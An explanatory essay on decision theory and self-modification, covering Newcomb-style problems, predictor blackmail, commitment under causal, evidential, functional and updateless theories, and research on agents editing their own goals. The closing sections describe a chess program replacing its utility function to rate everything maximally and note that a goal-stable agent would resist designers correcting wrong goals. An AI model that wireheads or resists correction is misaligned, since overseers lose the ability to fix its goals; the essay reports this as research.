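
*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a program about to play a game against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the program follows causal decision theory and can edit itself before it is copied, it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and 2 is better than 1. If the programs can edit themselves only after the copying, neither will make itself cooperate, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so both defect and get 1.

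If a causal agent could adopt any decision rule, it would choose to follow, from then on, whatever policy it would have been best to commit to at the moment of the change. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon. If a predictor examines the new program at one o'clock, the successor takes one box. If a predictor read the old program at eleven, and worked out from it which successor the agent would write and what that successor would do, the successor takes both boxes, because nothing that happened at noon could affect what she read at eleven. Any programs the successor writes will also treat noon as the dividing line.

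Other theories have no such cutoff. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that the output is the same wherever the procedure is carried out, including in a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. Such an agent takes one box whether the predictor examined it at eleven o'clock or at one. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory rests on a similar idea.

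Soares and Fallenstein show why the dividing line matters with an example. A researcher who can perfectly predict what a wealthy stock-trading program will do can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is sure the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If it could bind itself to refuse before she read its code, it would, and she would not release the virus.

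Now suppose that she already has the original code, but the agent can still edit itself before she decides. She will use the old code to predict whether the agent will make itself refuse. The agent reasons that its choice now can't affect what she finds in her copy. If the copy leads her to expect a refusal, she won't release the virus, whether or not the agent edits itself. If it doesn't, she will release the virus, and refusing will cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. Since the edit can only hurt, the agent doesn't make it, and the researcher blackmails it successfully. An agent certain that she would release the virus would even pay $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the edit. A functional agent treats its own choice and the choice in her copy as one choice, so it makes itself refuse.

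The successor also depends on what the agent expects to meet. If a causal agent expected to meet predictors who reward agents for always choosing the alphabetically first option, it would write a successor that did so. Causal agents would therefore not all adopt the same theory.

### A bet on the predictor

In the cases so far, a causal agent loses because someone predicted its choice before it could bind itself. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a second decision to Newcomb's problem, which he calls Newcomb insurance. After choosing your boxes, but before you learn what is in the opaque one, you bet on whether the predictor was right. Suppose, for illustration, that you must take one of two bets. The first wins $1,000 if she was right and loses $3,000 if she was wrong, and the second wins $3,000 if she was wrong and loses $1,000 if she was right.

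| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, bet that she was right | $998,000 | $2,000 |
| Take one, bet that she was wrong | $999,000 | $3,000 |

A causal agent who expects to take both boxes thinks the opaque one is almost certainly empty. It takes both and then, knowing the predictor is accurate, bets that the prediction was correct. The other plan would have paid $1,000 more whatever the prediction. This is awkward for causal theorists, whose main argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction.

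The agent would like to bind itself to the second plan, even though the prediction has already been made. But once it expected to follow that plan, it would think the opaque box was probably full. It would then prefer to bind itself to taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong, which pays $1,004,000 if the box is full. It would have to commit to the bet as well as the boxes, because if it could choose its bet after taking both, it would bet that she was right and get only $998,000. Neal accepts that a causal agent may have trouble settling on a choice, but thinks that reasonable ways of settling lead to a sensible decision. He also argues that nobody could set up this version without simulating people's thoughts.

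### Evidential agents and unwelcome news

Evidential agents also want to bind themselves. Everitt, Leike and Hutter consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes anyway. An evidential agent that has seen the contents will also take both, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about them. It can foresee this. If it looks, the predictor has probably predicted that it will take both, so it expects $11,000. If it doesn't look, it expects $990,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid free information, even though it has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports a 2024 proof by Michael Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

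If both boxes are transparent, the agent can't avoid seeing the money, so it would like to bind itself beforehand to take one box. A causal agent wants to do this only if the predictor hasn't examined it yet. An evidential agent wants to do it even after the predictor has filled the boxes, as long as it hasn't seen them, because binding itself would be evidence that the predictor expected it to take one box.

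Evidential agents are also open to their own kind of blackmail. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million in only two cases: when there will be no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, and when there will be a scandal and she predicts that it won't. The letter explains all this. On receiving it, an evidential agent reasons that paying would mean there was no scandal and refusing would mean there was one, so it pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent that pays loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. Before any letter arrives, an evidential agent would want to make itself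 refuse.

What an agent can infer from its own behaviour depends on how much of that behaviour it considers at once. Everitt, Leike and Hutter describe a world in which a harmful parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so an evidential agent doesn't pet kittens. Suppose the agent is sure to meet a kitten, and a doctor offers beforehand to remove any parasite for a fee worth 3. Half of all people carry the parasite, which makes its host ill straight away, at a loss of 10. Four in five carriers would pet a kitten, compared with one in five non-carriers.

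An evidential agent that treats only its next act as evidence puts its risk of illness at one half, expects to lose 5 without treatment, and sees the doctor. If it treats its whole plan as evidence, including its plan to leave alone a kitten it hasn't met yet, it puts its risk at one fifth and skips the doctor to save the fee. Everitt, Leike and Hutter prove that the two ways of evaluating are the same for a causal agent, because it doesn't treat its future acts as evidence.

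Before the prediction, a causal agent would want to commit to taking one box, but it would see no reason to commit to leaving kittens alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. They conclude that a predictor differs from a lesion because her prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. A functional agent therefore takes one box and pets the kitten.

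### Choosing before you observe

An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, responds to each observation in the way it would have judged best before observing anything. It would refuse to pay the researcher even if she had released the virus, so she never releases it. It behaves like a resolute planner but does not need to have made a plan beforehand.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance does at least as well as one that reacts to each observation, because reacting is one of the plans it can choose. That is true if you judge the plans before the agent has observed anything.

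*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, without taking its observations into account. It also assumes that if its rule were different, every copy of the rule would be different too. An updateless causal agent makes only the first change.

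| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Game against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both | Takes both | Defects |
| Evidential | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | Takes one | Takes one | Defects |
| Functional | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |

The second change is harder to make precise. A program without randomness can give only one answer to a given question, so it is logically impossible for it to give another. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to reason from the supposition that it does. Without the second change, an agent still gives in to the researcher who holds its original code.

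Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the first change can lead to a large loss. In their example, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a secret, costing you $1 million, unless you pay her $1,000 within a day. She starts it only if she predicts that you will pay, but nine times in 10,000 she makes this prediction about someone who will refuse. People who pay lose $1,000, while people who refuse lose $1 million on rare occasions, or $900 on average. A functional agent therefore refuses, even when it has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. It then loses $999,000 more than it would by paying, for an average saving of $100 that it can no longer make. If the blackmailer made this mistake 11 times in 10,000, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay.

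Someone who accepts separability will think refusing is clearly a mistake once the threat has arrived. It is also hard to say where the starting point lies. Suppose the agent learns, after receiving the threat, that this blackmailer makes mistakes far more often than the agent had assumed. If the agent may use this evidence, it has to explain why it may not also use the fact that it has received the threat. If it may not, it has to keep acting on a poor estimate.

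### Does it count against a theory?

Causal theorists usually say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford entry, they can agree that a rational person would prepare for the problem by becoming disposed to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. Similarly, in Parfit's robber case, it is rational for the man to take the drug but irrational to act as he does under its influence.

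Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. For example, a predictor might reward only those who always choose the alphabetically first option, which nobody would call a rational way to choose. But they think dismissing one-boxing in this way begs the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational. They also think the comparison fails, because the alphabet predictor rewards a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes you will take.

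Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. As far as they know, a functional agent would never want to modify itself in a fair problem, but they admit that fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose someone punishes everybody who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular functional agent. That agent always loses and a causal agent may win, although the punishment depends only on what each of them does. The problem seems unfair, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a general rule for excluding it.

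Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* calls a theory self-effacing if those who accept it would do best, by its own standards, to make themselves believe something else. He argues that this doesn't show that a theory is false. Suppose Satan ruled the universe and made life go badly for everyone who believed the best theory of rationality. They would have good reason to stop believing it, but it would still be the best theory. It also doesn't show much if a theory recommends itself. Someone who always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet will choose to keep this rule if the options are "keep" and "replace".

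In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in a similar way. In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She does better by eating any given slice, whatever she does about the others, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. If she decides about each slice separately, she eats them all. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some large number. They argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. Christopher Meacham replied in 2010 that this principle has surprising consequences in other debates and that we should reject it. The principle also seems to excuse the professor with circular preferences, who loses money only because she can't bind herself to refuse the dean's offers.

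Whether self-modification counts against a theory depends on why the agent would want it. If Satan punished people for holding a belief, no theory could protect its followers from that. A causal agent, however, wants to change because, by the standard it uses before the prediction, it will choose badly afterwards. A causal theorist can fairly answer that the standard is the same at both times, and that only a choice made before the prediction can affect it. This is a reasonable defence of an agent already facing the boxes, but not of a designer who builds a causal agent that predictors will examine later, since causal decision theory itself would advise her to build something else.

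### Would an agent change its goals?

The agents discussed so far change how they choose but not what they want. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) examines when an agent would also change its goals. In its example, a program plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug lets the program enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

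Suppose a chess program can enter a command that would make it satisfied with everything. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it enters the command. An "ignorant" agent judges by its current utility function but assumes that its edits won't affect its later choices. It is therefore indifferent to editing itself and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it foresees how an edit would change its later choices, much as a sophisticated planner would. It leaves its goals alone because it predicts that a program satisfied with everything would play chess badly. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that chooses perfectly makes only harmless edits.

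This stability has drawbacks. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goals, it will resist attempts to correct them. If they meant its goals to change as it learned more, it will want to prevent those changes.

The proof assumes that the agent discounts at a constant rate and that its surroundings don't respond when it modifies itself. An agent with present bias violates the first assumption and would want to change how its later selves discount. If the second assumption fails, an agent could benefit from changing what it wants. The café owner whose threat of a price war failed to deter a rival might have kept every rival away by becoming someone who enjoyed price wars, as long as the rivals could tell.

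The agent must also choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that sometimes choose an option slightly worse than the best one. Because agents discount the future, an edit that does great harm much later can look like a tiny mistake now. In the worst case, an agent whose choices are each at most ε worse than the best one, as valued at the time, can lose up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ after *t* steps, where γ is its discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the agent's future is never worth more than 10, and mistakes of at most 0.01 could lose it all of that within 70 steps. An agent that always chooses the option it judges best, but has slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discounting, can lose no more than it could if it were unable to edit itself. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that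 every imperfect agent would deteriorate in this way.
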